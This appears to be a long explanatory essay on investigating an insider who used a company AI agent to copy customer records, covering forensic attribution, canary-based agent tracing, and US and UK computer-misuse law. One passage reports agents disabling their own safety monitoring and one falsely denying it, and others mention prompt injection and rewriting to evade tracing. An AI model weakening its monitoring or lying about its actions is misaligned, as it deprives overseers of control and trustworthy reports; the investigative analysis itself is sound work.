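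The physical evidence does not depend on the chatbot account. Office cameras allegedly recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, and a camera installed after the discovery filmed him checking behind the television where the recorder had been. But OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card, so it is unclear whether it captured a conversation. Prosecutors have since alleged that he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

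### One timeline and its rival explanations

Investigators should correct for differences between clocks, then put the agent's log, the database log and the records of Dana's movements on one timeline. Suppose her laptop records a fingerprint unlock at 15:51 and she signs in to the agent at 15:52. The prompt arrives at 16:00, copying starts at 16:01, and someone chooses "Continue" at 16:13. The last copy finishes at 16:23. The office door records her leaving at 17:10, and at 20:30 someone opens the copied files from her home connection.

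Each entry should show its source and whether it is a record or an inference. For example, "Dana's account sent the prompt" is a record, but "Dana sent the prompt" is an inference. Investigators can then compare possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Dana directed the agent | The prompt came from her usual device while she was using it, and she later opened the files. |
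| Someone stole her login | The session came from an unfamiliar device or place, or Dana was demonstrably elsewhere. |
| An outsider used prompt injection | A document or email that the agent read contains the instruction, and her own prompt asks for something else. |
| A colleague gave the instruction | Someone else used her unlocked computer or shared session, or a message from a manager told her to make the copy. |
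| The agent made an error | Her prompt asks for a smaller job or another destination, and the tool calls depart from it. |

Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Dana's new job gives her a motive, but she would have the same offer even if a thief had used her login. The fingerprint unlock is more useful because a thief working remotely would not normally produce one. It does not rule out a colleague who sat down at her desk at 15:58, so investigators still need to ask who was in the room.

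A manager's instruction would not change who typed the prompt, but it could change what Dana believed she was allowed to do, and it might make the manager responsible too. Nian and colleagues cite research showing that when several people use one agent with a common memory, the agent can apply material from one user's work to another's without any attacker. Investigators should therefore also check what colleagues had asked the agent to do before Dana's session.

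An expert can test for error by rerunning the prompt on the same model version with harmless data. If the agent repeatedly sends a small backup job to the wrong place, Dana's claim that the breach was an accident becomes more believable. An error would explain little, however, if her prompt names all 40,000 records and her own storage.

### Asking the agent what happened

Before asking the agent why it copied the records, investigators should save its conversation and memory, since new questions may change both. They should treat any answer as a lead to check.

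In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. Anyone who relied on the agent's denial would have been wrong about what it had done.

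An agent's answers about its reasons are even less reliable. The model generates its explanation as new text, which may not match what caused the earlier action. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. For example, "Why did Dana tell you to take the records?" assumes that Dana gave the order. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for investigating groups of AI agents that stores such explanations but never uses them as evidence of cause. This rule is also sound for investigating a single agent.

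The agent's messages to Dana during the session are different, because a warning on her screen shows what she had the chance to read, even if the warning was inaccurate.

### Measuring the gaps in the chain

Nian and colleagues offer a way to measure how much of a delegation chain the records preserve. They call it attribution completeness:

`AC = relevant actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions`

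In Dana's case, the chain runs from the copying tool to the agent to Dana. Suppose the agent's software restarted after the eleventh tool call and left the session number out of the last three log entries. Investigators could then fully link 11 of the 14 calls to her prompt, so attribution completeness would be 11/14, or about 0.79.

A companion measure, attribution chain depth, is the average number of links recovered per call. Eleven calls have all three links and three calls have two, so the average is (11 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 14, or about 2.8 out of 3. In those three calls, the missing link is the one to Dana, so the records still identify the agent for every call.

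The completeness score of 0.79 is the share of calls that can be fully traced, not the probability that Dana did it. If a thief had used her login, all 14 calls might still lead back to her account, and the score would be 1. The score also gives every call equal weight, regardless of size. The first 13 calls copied 3,000 records each and the last copied 1,000, so the three incomplete calls account for 7,000 of the 40,000 records, or 17.5%.

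The developer's copy of the conversation could close the gap if it contains the agent's requests for all 14 calls. The storage company's upload records might also show that the last three transfers belonged to the same session as the others. Investigators should also check whether anyone else was using the service account at the time. Even without a session number, a civil jury could easily infer from circumstantial evidence that the calls were all one job, because the twelfth began at record 33,001, where the eleventh had stopped, and sent the data to the same place.

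This kind of gap is realistic. Nian and colleagues tested software that checks tool calls before they run. It blocked all 48 attacks in their test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identified the software and session behind each call, but not the full chain back to whoever had delegated the work.

The researchers also tested a way to recover missing information by hiding statistical signals in the text each agent writes. With four to six agents working together, it matched about 82% to 87% of tokens (fragments of text) to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for the comparison methods. The signals must be in place before the breach, and they identify an agent, not its user. The researchers built all the tools in these tests themselves and have not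 yet run a complete audit on a single working system.

### Tracing an unknown agent

Dana's employer already knows which agent copied the records. Sometimes a company sees an unfamiliar agent collecting data and does not know who runs it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find the account behind it when the agent uses a model hosted by a developer:

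1. An authorized investigator places distinctive content, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it.
2. The agent passes the content to its model, so it enters the developer's logs.
3. The investigator gives the developer a description of the content and a narrow time window.
4. The developer searches its logs and returns a ranked list of matching sessions and accounts.

The simplest canary is a unique reference number, which works well if the operator is not trying to hide, but software that rewrites incoming text can remove it. The researchers therefore also used combinations of broader features, such as the tone of a message or the layout of a web page. In the tests below, they planted five features and counted a match if the developer's software detected at least three in conversations, or at least four in the other settings.

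| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeated the method in most conversations. The adversary knew the full list of possible features but not which five the investigator had chosen. But in separate tests, rewriting removed useful details from messages and made the hacking agent solve fewer exercises.

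The false matches matter more for attribution. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would put about 150 of them on the list. With nine planted features and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but the method then found only 79% of the marked conversations. The results also come from laboratory tests on synthetic conversations, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

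An employer working with an authorized investigator and the developer could use this method to trace an agent that keeps returning to the employer's systems. The method cannot trace an agent that has already finished, or one whose model runs on the operator's own computers. A match identifies only an account, so the investigator would still have to find out who was using it.

### Stating the degree of confidence

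Sardianos and colleagues suggest limiting each conclusion to what the evidence can support. They propose four levels:

- **E0:** a plausible story based on the log, which can only suggest lines of inquiry.
- **E1:** a sealed record with proof that nothing is missing or altered, which supports a description of what it contains.
- **E2:** the same record plus replays that remove an agent or event to see whether the harm still occurs, which supports a claim about cause.
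- **E3:** the same evidence confirmed by independent records from another organisation, which supports naming the responsible person or company.

The replays can give misleading results when several agents could do the same job. Suppose Dana had used two agents, either of which would have copied everything if the other had stopped. Removing one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Sardianos and colleagues therefore compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

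`ρ = (effect of removing all - sum of individual effects) / effect of removing all`

Here, removing both agents prevents the breach, an effect of 1, and removing either alone has an effect of 0. The result is (1 - 0) / 1 = 1, so the agents caused the harm as a group. If the agents instead worked in sequence and each was essential, the result would be (1 - 2) / 1 = -1. Neither result reduces Dana's responsibility, because she directed both agents.

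Nobody has yet tested HANSARD as a working system, and its top level is stricter than the law. A court can hold Dana responsible on a confession or a witness's testimony, without a second organisation's logs. Still, requiring independent confirmation before naming someone is a good habit for an employer. In Dana's case, the storage company's records could provide it.

The investigator's report should give a separate confidence level for each conclusion. UK intelligence analysts use a scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90% and "almost certain" means 95% or more. On the evidence supposed here, it is almost certain that the agent copied 40,000 records to Dana's storage and that the instruction came from her account. It is highly likely that Dana typed it, given the fingerprint unlock and the later use of the files from her home. If a colleague admitted to using her computer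 at 15:58, the investigator would have to lower the estimate that Dana typed the instruction, but not the other two.

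## Applying the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Even if it is certain that Dana typed the instruction, she committed a federal computer crime only if her conduct fits the terms of an offence. The main statute to consider is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 anti-hacking law codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims with large enough losses can sue under the same definitions. The Act does not mention AI, so courts have to apply wording that Congress chose long before AI agents existed.

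### The offences

Three paragraphs of section 1030(a) matter most for an insider breach, and the last of them contains three separate damage offences.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and so obtaining information | The person intends the access |
| (a)(4) | Doing the same in a way that furthers a fraud and obtains something of value | The person acts knowingly and intends to defraud |
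| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage without authorization | The person sends it knowingly and intends the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorization and so causing damage | The person intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization and so causing damage and loss | The person intends the access, but need not foresee the damage |

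The computer must generally be a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce. In practice, almost anything connected to the internet qualifies, including the database of Dana's employer.

"Without authorization" describes someone who has no permission to use the computer at all. A person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". "Exceeds authorized access" is the phrase that applies to current employees, and it does not appear in (a)(5)(B) or (a)(5)(C). An employee who is allowed to use a system therefore normally cannot commit either offence on it.

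Dana copied records, so (a)(2) fits her conduct best. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for private financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. Prosecutors would point to her new job as evidence that she acted for financial gain.

### Access: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Dana's first defence might be that she did not "access" anything, because the agent opened the database. The Ninth Circuit, in a dispute about shopping, was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the Act.

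The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. If a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

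Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity bypassed it with an update within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity also chose not to send a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) treats this choice as central to the dispute. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of covert intrusion and told it to stop. Amazon sued a few days later, in November.

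On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She found that Perplexity had probably entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Her order barred the Assistant from Amazon.com and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

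Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social-media accounts in one place, and its users willingly shared their Facebook logins. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, but it continued, and the Ninth Circuit held that this continued access was unauthorized. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the owner of a system may shut out a third party even if account holders have let it in. Perplexity had likewise continued after Amazon sent it a letter telling it to stop.

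On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. The judges found that Perplexity's own computers did not communicate with Amazon's. They also rejected the view that Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon, concluding that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies but not software. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

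The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil cases under the Act because the same words define the crime. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Power Ventures* on its facts. Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas Perplexity's instructions went through the user's computer. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the earlier decision had also focused on authorization and largely assumed access. The judges accepted that the Assistant does more than a passive program such as the one in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a district court found no access by a browser extension that merely collected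 data already sent to users.

### The arguments on each side

Amazon's best argument is about vague instructions. Its request for a rehearing, quoted by MediaPost, gives the example of a user who types "order paper towels". Perplexity's software chooses Amazon, submits the user's stored login and clicks through the secured pages. The user never chose Amazon, so it seems odd to say that the user entered the site. Judge Eric Tung, one of the three judges at the June hearing, suggested a similar comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia, an investment website.

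Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Nobody would say that the browser's maker had accessed the shop's website. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court did not choose between the comparisons.

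Perplexity has the better argument when a user names the shop and the product. Its argument is weaker for the paper towels, because its software then makes the choice that matters. The ruling also depends heavily on the route the instructions take. If Perplexity's servers had sent the same clicks straight to Amazon, it would have had the same control over the purchase but a much weaker defence.

### How far the ruling goes

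The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered enough loss. The ruling covers one technical design and two statutes, the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. California defines "access" more broadly, but the judges held that liability under its law also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access. They left open claims in contract and tort, and the possibility that a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow the decision.

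Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 judges on 18 August, arguing that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon has not proved this, but the ruling depends so heavily on how Comet works that different facts could change the result.

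### Applying the access ruling to Dana

The ruling helps Perplexity by treating the user as the person who accesses the computer, but the same reasoning works against an insider. If a shopper accesses Amazon by asking the Assistant for a product, then Dana accessed the customer database by asking the company's agent for 40,000 records. The paper-towel argument would not help her, because she chose the records and their destination.

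Dana's lawyer could still argue that the company's software opened the company's database. A Comet user shops with their own browser and account, whereas Dana's agent used the company's service account and may have run entirely on the company's servers. This defence is probably weak, because the software acted on her instructions and the criminal-law rule of innocent agency also holds the person using a tool responsible. Her stronger defence is that she had permission.

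### Authorization: *Van Buren* and the 8,000 records

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) is the Supreme Court's leading decision on insiders. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access.

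The majority treated access as a gate that is either up or down. A person breaks this law by getting into a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, employees whose employer allowed only business use could become criminals by sending a personal email or reading the news on a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, drew on property law, under which a parking attendant may drive a customer's car to a space but has no right to take it on a private trip.

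Dana was disloyal and almost certainly broke company rules when she copied the 8,000 records that her own login could open, but under *Van Buren* this probably was not an offence under (a)(2) or (a)(4). Using an AI agent to copy the records faster does not change this, because she could already open them.

The employer might reply that its written policy put the records off limits. A rule against copying records for personal use would not do this, because it limits what people do with data they may open. A rule that sales staff must not open other teams' records is more promising because it limits access itself, but the Supreme Court left open whether such a rule is enough without a technical barrier. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), an employee who was at home ill had broken company policy by asking a colleague to use her login and fetch a spreadsheet of work passwords. A federal appeals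 court in Philadelphia held that, without some form of hacking, current employees do not violate the Act merely by breaking workplace computer rules.

### The 32,000 records behind the service account

Dana's own login did not have access to the other 32,000 records, but the agent's service account did, and *Van Buren* does not explain which account's access counts.

The case against Dana is that permission to use the agent did not entitle her to everything it could read. The company had limited her own access to 8,000 records, and she knew or could easily have found out that the rest were closed to her. The agent had wider access, which it may have needed for legitimate work. For example, an agent must read every record to calculate the average order across the company, even for an analyst who needs only that figure.

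Prosecutors could also cite *United States v. Nosal* (2016), a Ninth Circuit decision about people who had left an executive-search firm to start a competitor. After the firm ended their access, they used a current employee's login, with her permission, to take data from its database. The court upheld David Nosal's convictions as an accomplice, although others had downloaded the data. The employee could not give them permission that the firm had withdrawn, and *Power Ventures* rests on a similar principle. An AI agent has even less power than a colleague to grant permission, so the fact that it opens a record does not show that the company agreed.

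Dana's lawyer would answer that the company did agree when it gave her the agent. She signed in under her own name, stole no password and broke no technical control. The company had invited her to use the agent, whereas Nosal's associates had lost their access. The word "so" in the statutory definition also supports her case, because in *Van Buren* the Court read "not entitled so to obtain" as referring to information that a person may not obtain through a computer she is authorized to use. Dana was authorized to use the agent, and it supplied the records without any trick on her part.

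The rule of lenity also supports her. Most employees do not know what a service account can read. Suppose a colleague asks the same agent for "our largest customers" and receives ten records from outside his own permissions. He should not have to wonder whether he has come close to a federal crime. The intent requirement would probably protect him, but a court may prefer a clearer rule.

How the company configured the agent could decide the matter. If the agent normally checked each user's permissions and Dana got around the check, for instance by falsely claiming to be an administrator, her conduct would look much more like breaking in. If the company had deliberately given all its sales staff full access to the database through the agent, she would have a good defence. In the invented case, the company seems simply to have given the agent too much access. Dana probably has a slightly better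 argument than the prosecution in a criminal court, but no appellate decision appears to settle the point.

A warning from the agent would help prosecutors show that the defendant knew about the limit. But if the warning had a "Continue" button beneath it, her lawyer could argue that the company let anyone who asked go past the limit.

### State of mind

Under (a)(2), prosecutors must show that Dana intended the access they say was forbidden, so an accidental click is not enough. If she honestly believed that the agent would show her only records she was allowed to see, she did not intend to exceed her permissions. Such a belief would be implausible if her prompt asked for "all 40,000 records" and she knew that her own limit was 8,000. Prosecutors need not prove that she planned to sell anything, though a plan to profit could make the offence a felony.

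The fraud offence in (a)(4) also requires that the person use the forbidden access to further a scheme of deception and obtain something of value. It does not apply if the person gained only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. If Dana had lied about her role to make the agent release the records, prosecutors could argue for (a)(4) as well as (a)(2). Otherwise, they would have to find deception elsewhere, perhaps in a false statement to her manager about why she needed the data.

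### Information, damage and the $5,000 loss

Dana obtained information when the agent copied the records to her storage. If the agent had instead read all 40,000 records and shown her only a sales total, she would have obtained the total, but a court might not find that she had obtained each customer's details.

Copying data is usually not "damage" under the Act, which defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The company still has its records and can use them, so the offences in (a)(5) mainly concern insiders who delete or alter data.

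The Act defines "loss" separately, to cover the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. A private claim under the Act must involve one of five kinds of harm, and most claimants rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The others include physical injury and a threat to public health or safety. Prosecutors do not need to prove a $5,000 loss for a basic charge under (a)(2).

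If the 8,000 records fall outside the Act, only the part of the employer's $90,000 response bill connected with the other 32,000 should count. Splitting the bill in proportion to the number of records would give 32,000/40,000 × $90,000, or $72,000. Response costs do not divide so neatly, but even 6% of the bill, $5,400, would pass the threshold. Without a violation, however, the employer has no claim under the Act, no matter how much it spent.

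The type of cost matters as well. The majority in *Van Buren* observed that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. The employer can count what it spent finding out how the agent reached the records and checking its own systems. It will have more trouble counting money spent finding out what the competitor did with the customer list. The customers' $600,000 probably does not count if it came from later misuse of their details.

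### An insider whose access has ended

Suppose Dana's employment and all her permissions ended on Friday, but the company forgot to disable the agent's phone app. On Saturday she tells the agent to copy the records. Her position is now much worse because she has no permission to use any part of the system, including the 8,000 records she could open on Friday.

She could argue that she still had authorization because the app worked. Courts have not generally accepted that a working password amounts to permission. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), the Ninth Circuit noted that nobody disputed that Christopher Brekka, a former employee, would have acted without authorization if he had logged in after leaving, even though his login still worked. The employer lost because the evidence did not show that Brekka was the person who had used the login.

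AI agents add a problem of timing. Dana might tell the agent on Friday morning, while still employed, to copy the records on Sunday night. Prosecutors would argue that she arranged access that took place on Sunday, when she had no permission. Her lawyer would argue that she was authorized to do everything she did herself at the time she did it. The prosecution's argument seems stronger if she knew on Friday that she would no longer be employed by Sunday.

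### An insider who orders deletion

A current employee who orders an agent to delete data can commit an offence even if she is allowed to open and edit that data. Under (a)(5)(A), only the damage has to be unauthorized, not the access, so the *Van Buren* defence does not protect her.

In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), Michael Thomas, who managed a software company's computer systems, deleted hundreds of files, including backups, and then resigned. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, so he could not have caused damage without authorization. The federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld his conviction, reasoning that his permission to delete some files in the course of his work did not extend to crippling the company's systems.

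If Dana told the agent to destroy the 8,000 records she normally worked with, the same reasoning would apply. The offence under (a)(5)(A) covers a person who "causes the transmission" of a command. This wording suits an AI agent well, because Dana sends a sentence and the agent turns it into the command that deletes the data. Prosecutors could charge her whether the command came from an agent or from her own keyboard, as with the deletions alleged against Muneeb Akhter.

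They would have to prove that she intended the damage. If she asked the agent to "tidy up the customer folder" and it deleted everything, she probably would not be guilty under (a)(5)(A). Normally, (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) would not apply either, since she had permission to use the system. But if she gave the same careless instruction on Saturday, after her access had ended, both could apply. Under (a)(5)(B), they would have to prove that she was reckless, meaning she knew of a serious risk of damage and took it anyway. Under (a)(5)(C), they would have to prove only that her unauthorized access caused damage and loss.

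### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise certain prosecutions of people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. It lists the CFAA and the federal identity-fraud and wire-fraud statutes, along with all other applicable criminal laws. It also mentions using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

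This may make a federal prosecutor more willing to take Dana's case, but it does not change what the prosecutor has to prove. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, confirms that the order creates no new offence, and a president cannot change the elements of a statute. Section 4 also applies only where the access or damage is already illegal, so copying the 8,000 records is not unauthorized access now unless it already was before June 2026.

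The order does not mention the charging policy that the Justice Department announced in May 2022. Under that policy, prosecutors should charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if computer code or configuration, and not just a rule in the staff handbook, separates the forbidden area from the rest of the system. The policy is hard to apply to Dana's case because the configuration of her own login closed off the 32,000 records, but the agent's configuration did not.

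### Trade secrets and wire fraud

Two other federal offences could cover the 8,000 records, because neither depends on unauthorized access to a computer.

The first is theft of trade secrets, under 18 U.S.C. 1832. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A customer list with prices and buying habits can qualify, while a list of names from a public directory usually cannot. Prosecutors must show that Dana knowingly took the information without permission, intended it to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. The maximum sentence for an individual is ten years. A related offence, economic espionage under section 1831, applies if the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation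 or agent working for one.

The service account could also weaken the employer's case here. If every salesperson could obtain all 40,000 records by asking the agent, Dana's lawyer would argue that the company had not taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The law does not require perfect security, so confidentiality agreements, passwords and staff training would help the company answer that argument.

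The second offence is wire fraud, under 18 U.S.C. 1343, which has a usual maximum sentence of 20 years. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception using interstate electronic communications. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a business's confidential information counts as property for this purpose. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter had leaked the contents of forthcoming columns to share traders while pretending to keep them confidential. Prosecutors could similarly argue that Dana took the records while pretending to do her ordinary job. They would need evidence of deception, because disloyalty alone is not fraud. Wire fraud is also a poor fit for an insider who only deletes data, since destroying an employer's property is not obtaining it.

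## Applying computer-misuse law in the United Kingdom and the European Union

If Dana and her employer were in London, prosecutors would turn first to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Like the CFAA, it long predates AI agents, but its wording applies well to them. It may also cover some copying that the American statute does not.

### Section 1 and the word "causes"

Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorized, and the person must know this at the time. The maximum sentence is two years.

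Dana caused a computer to perform a function when she sent her prompt. The function can take place on her own laptop or phone and the data can be on any other computer, so she does not have to open the database herself. She therefore has very little basis for a defence that the agent did it. By contrast, someone who only reads data on a colleague's screen commits no offence under section 1, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales.

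Prosecutors also do not have to prove that Dana secured access, only that she intended to. She could be guilty at 16:00, when she sent the prompt, even if the agent had crashed before copying anything. The same rule helps prosecutors if she tells the agent on Friday to make the copy on Sunday, after her job has ended. On Friday she already causes a computer to perform a function, intending access that she knows will be unauthorised. Her lawyer could point out that the section uses the present tense, but that defence seems weak.

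*Amazon v. Perplexity* depended on the route the instructions took. That route would matter less in England, because a developer whose servers send instructions also causes a computer to perform a function. The developer would still have to intend the access and know that it was unauthorized.

Courts seldom lack jurisdiction because an agent's servers are abroad. For a section 1 offence in England, it is enough that Dana was in England when she sent the prompt, or that the computer holding the data was there.

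### What counts as access and consent

Section 17 gives "access" a wide meaning. A person secures access to data by causing a computer to do any of four things:

- alter or erase the data;
- copy or move it to another storage medium, or to a different place in the same one;
- use it;
- output it, for example by displaying it on a screen.

Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and does not have consent from anyone who is. The consent must be for access by that particular person, which matters when the software's login gives access to more than the employee's does. The definition does not mention passwords or technical barriers.

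Prosecutors must also prove that the person knew there was no consent. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, recklessness is not enough. So an employee who wonders whether the agent should be showing her a record but carries on is not guilty under section 1 unless the evidence shows that she knew there was no consent.

### *Bignell* and *Allison*

Two English cases from the 1990s deal with insiders, and they point in different directions.

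In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two Metropolitan Police officers had computer operators look up the registration and ownership of two cars for private reasons. The High Court held that they had not committed an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Mr Justice Astill reasoned that Parliament had passed the Act to stop people breaking into computer systems (O'Hanlon, 1997, *Access to police computer was authorised*). The officers were entitled to information at that level, and a bad purpose did not make their access unauthorized. The US Supreme Court reached much the same result in *Van Buren* (2021).

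The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected that reasoning two years later in an extradition case. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida could access customer accounts she had not been assigned. According to the US charges, she did so and passed details to others, who forged credit cards. Police arrested one alleged conspirator, Allison, in England, so the English courts had to decide whether the analyst's conduct would have been an offence under the 1990 Act.

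The Lords held that it would. SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), a law report, explains that permission to access one piece of data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The lower courts had confused kinds of data with kinds of access. To open those particular accounts, she needed consent from someone entitled to control them, and nobody had given it. The fact that her login worked on them did not amount to consent.

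The Lords nevertheless thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right, for a different reason. The officers might merely have asked an operator for information, and the operator had authority to answer police requests made in the proper form. On that view, nobody had obtained unauthorized access.

### The 32,000 records

*Allison* is a strong precedent against Dana. The analyst in that case could open accounts outside her assigned work, just as Dana could reach records outside her own permissions. The company had consented to Dana seeing 8,000 records. Its service account could read another 32,000, but that did not by itself mean the company had consented to her seeing them.

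Dana's best reply comes from the Lords' explanation of *Bignell*. She could compare the agent to the police operator, because the company had authorized the agent to read the whole database and answer requests from staff, and she only made a request.

The comparison probably fails because the operator was a person who received a request and then chose to run a search. No one stood between Dana and the database, and her own typing set the computers going. The argument would be stronger if she had emailed a colleague in the data team, who then used the agent for her in good faith. Even then, prosecutors could rely on innocent agency, which would treat the unwitting colleague as her tool.

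Dana could still argue that the company had consented by giving her the agent. The Crown Prosecution Service takes *Allison* to mean that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. It tells prosecutors to look at the employment contract, any spoken advice and ordinary office practice. If her colleagues regularly used the agent to pull company-wide customer lists and no manager objected, a jury might well doubt that there was a limit, or that she knew of one. If her training had told her that she could use only her own team's records, the prosecution would have a good case. It would not need to show that she had bypassed a technical control, so it would probably have a better chance in London than under the CFAA.

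### The 8,000 records

The two countries may differ more over the records that Dana could open herself. Under *Van Buren*, her bad purpose probably does not make the copying an offence. In England, section 17 treats copying data and displaying it as separate kinds of access. If the company's rules forbade her to copy the records elsewhere, prosecutors could also argue that it had consented only to her reading them on a screen.

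*Bignell* does not clearly rule out this argument. Mr Justice Astill found that the officers had authority at least to use the data and have it output, but he did not have to decide whether they had authority to copy it to private storage. English courts have since convicted police officers under section 1 for searching police databases for private reasons, which is close to what Van Buren did.

Dana's defence would be stronger if her job included exporting records, say to prepare sales reports. She would then have had consent to copy them, and only where she sent them and why would be wrong. Her lawyer could argue that section 17 does not distinguish between storage media. The point is unsettled, but an employer that wants to rely on the criminal law should state in writing which records staff may copy, and to where.

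If the access was unauthorized, section 2 raises the maximum sentence to five years for anyone who intended it to lead to a more serious offence. For that offence, prosecutors would more likely rely on fraud by abuse of position than on theft. The auditor behind the Morrisons data leak was convicted of fraud, among other offences. Theft would probably not apply, because English law does not treat confidential information as property that a person can steal. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who took an advance copy of an exam paper to read the questions avoided a theft conviction for this reason.

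### Deletion and serious damage

Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers an insider who tells an agent to delete or corrupt data. The person must do an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, know that it is unauthorized, and either intend to impair a computer, program or data or be reckless about doing so. Blocking access to data also counts, even temporarily. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Under the section, a reference to doing an act "includes a reference to causing an act to ...", so instructing an agent plainly meets the act requirement.

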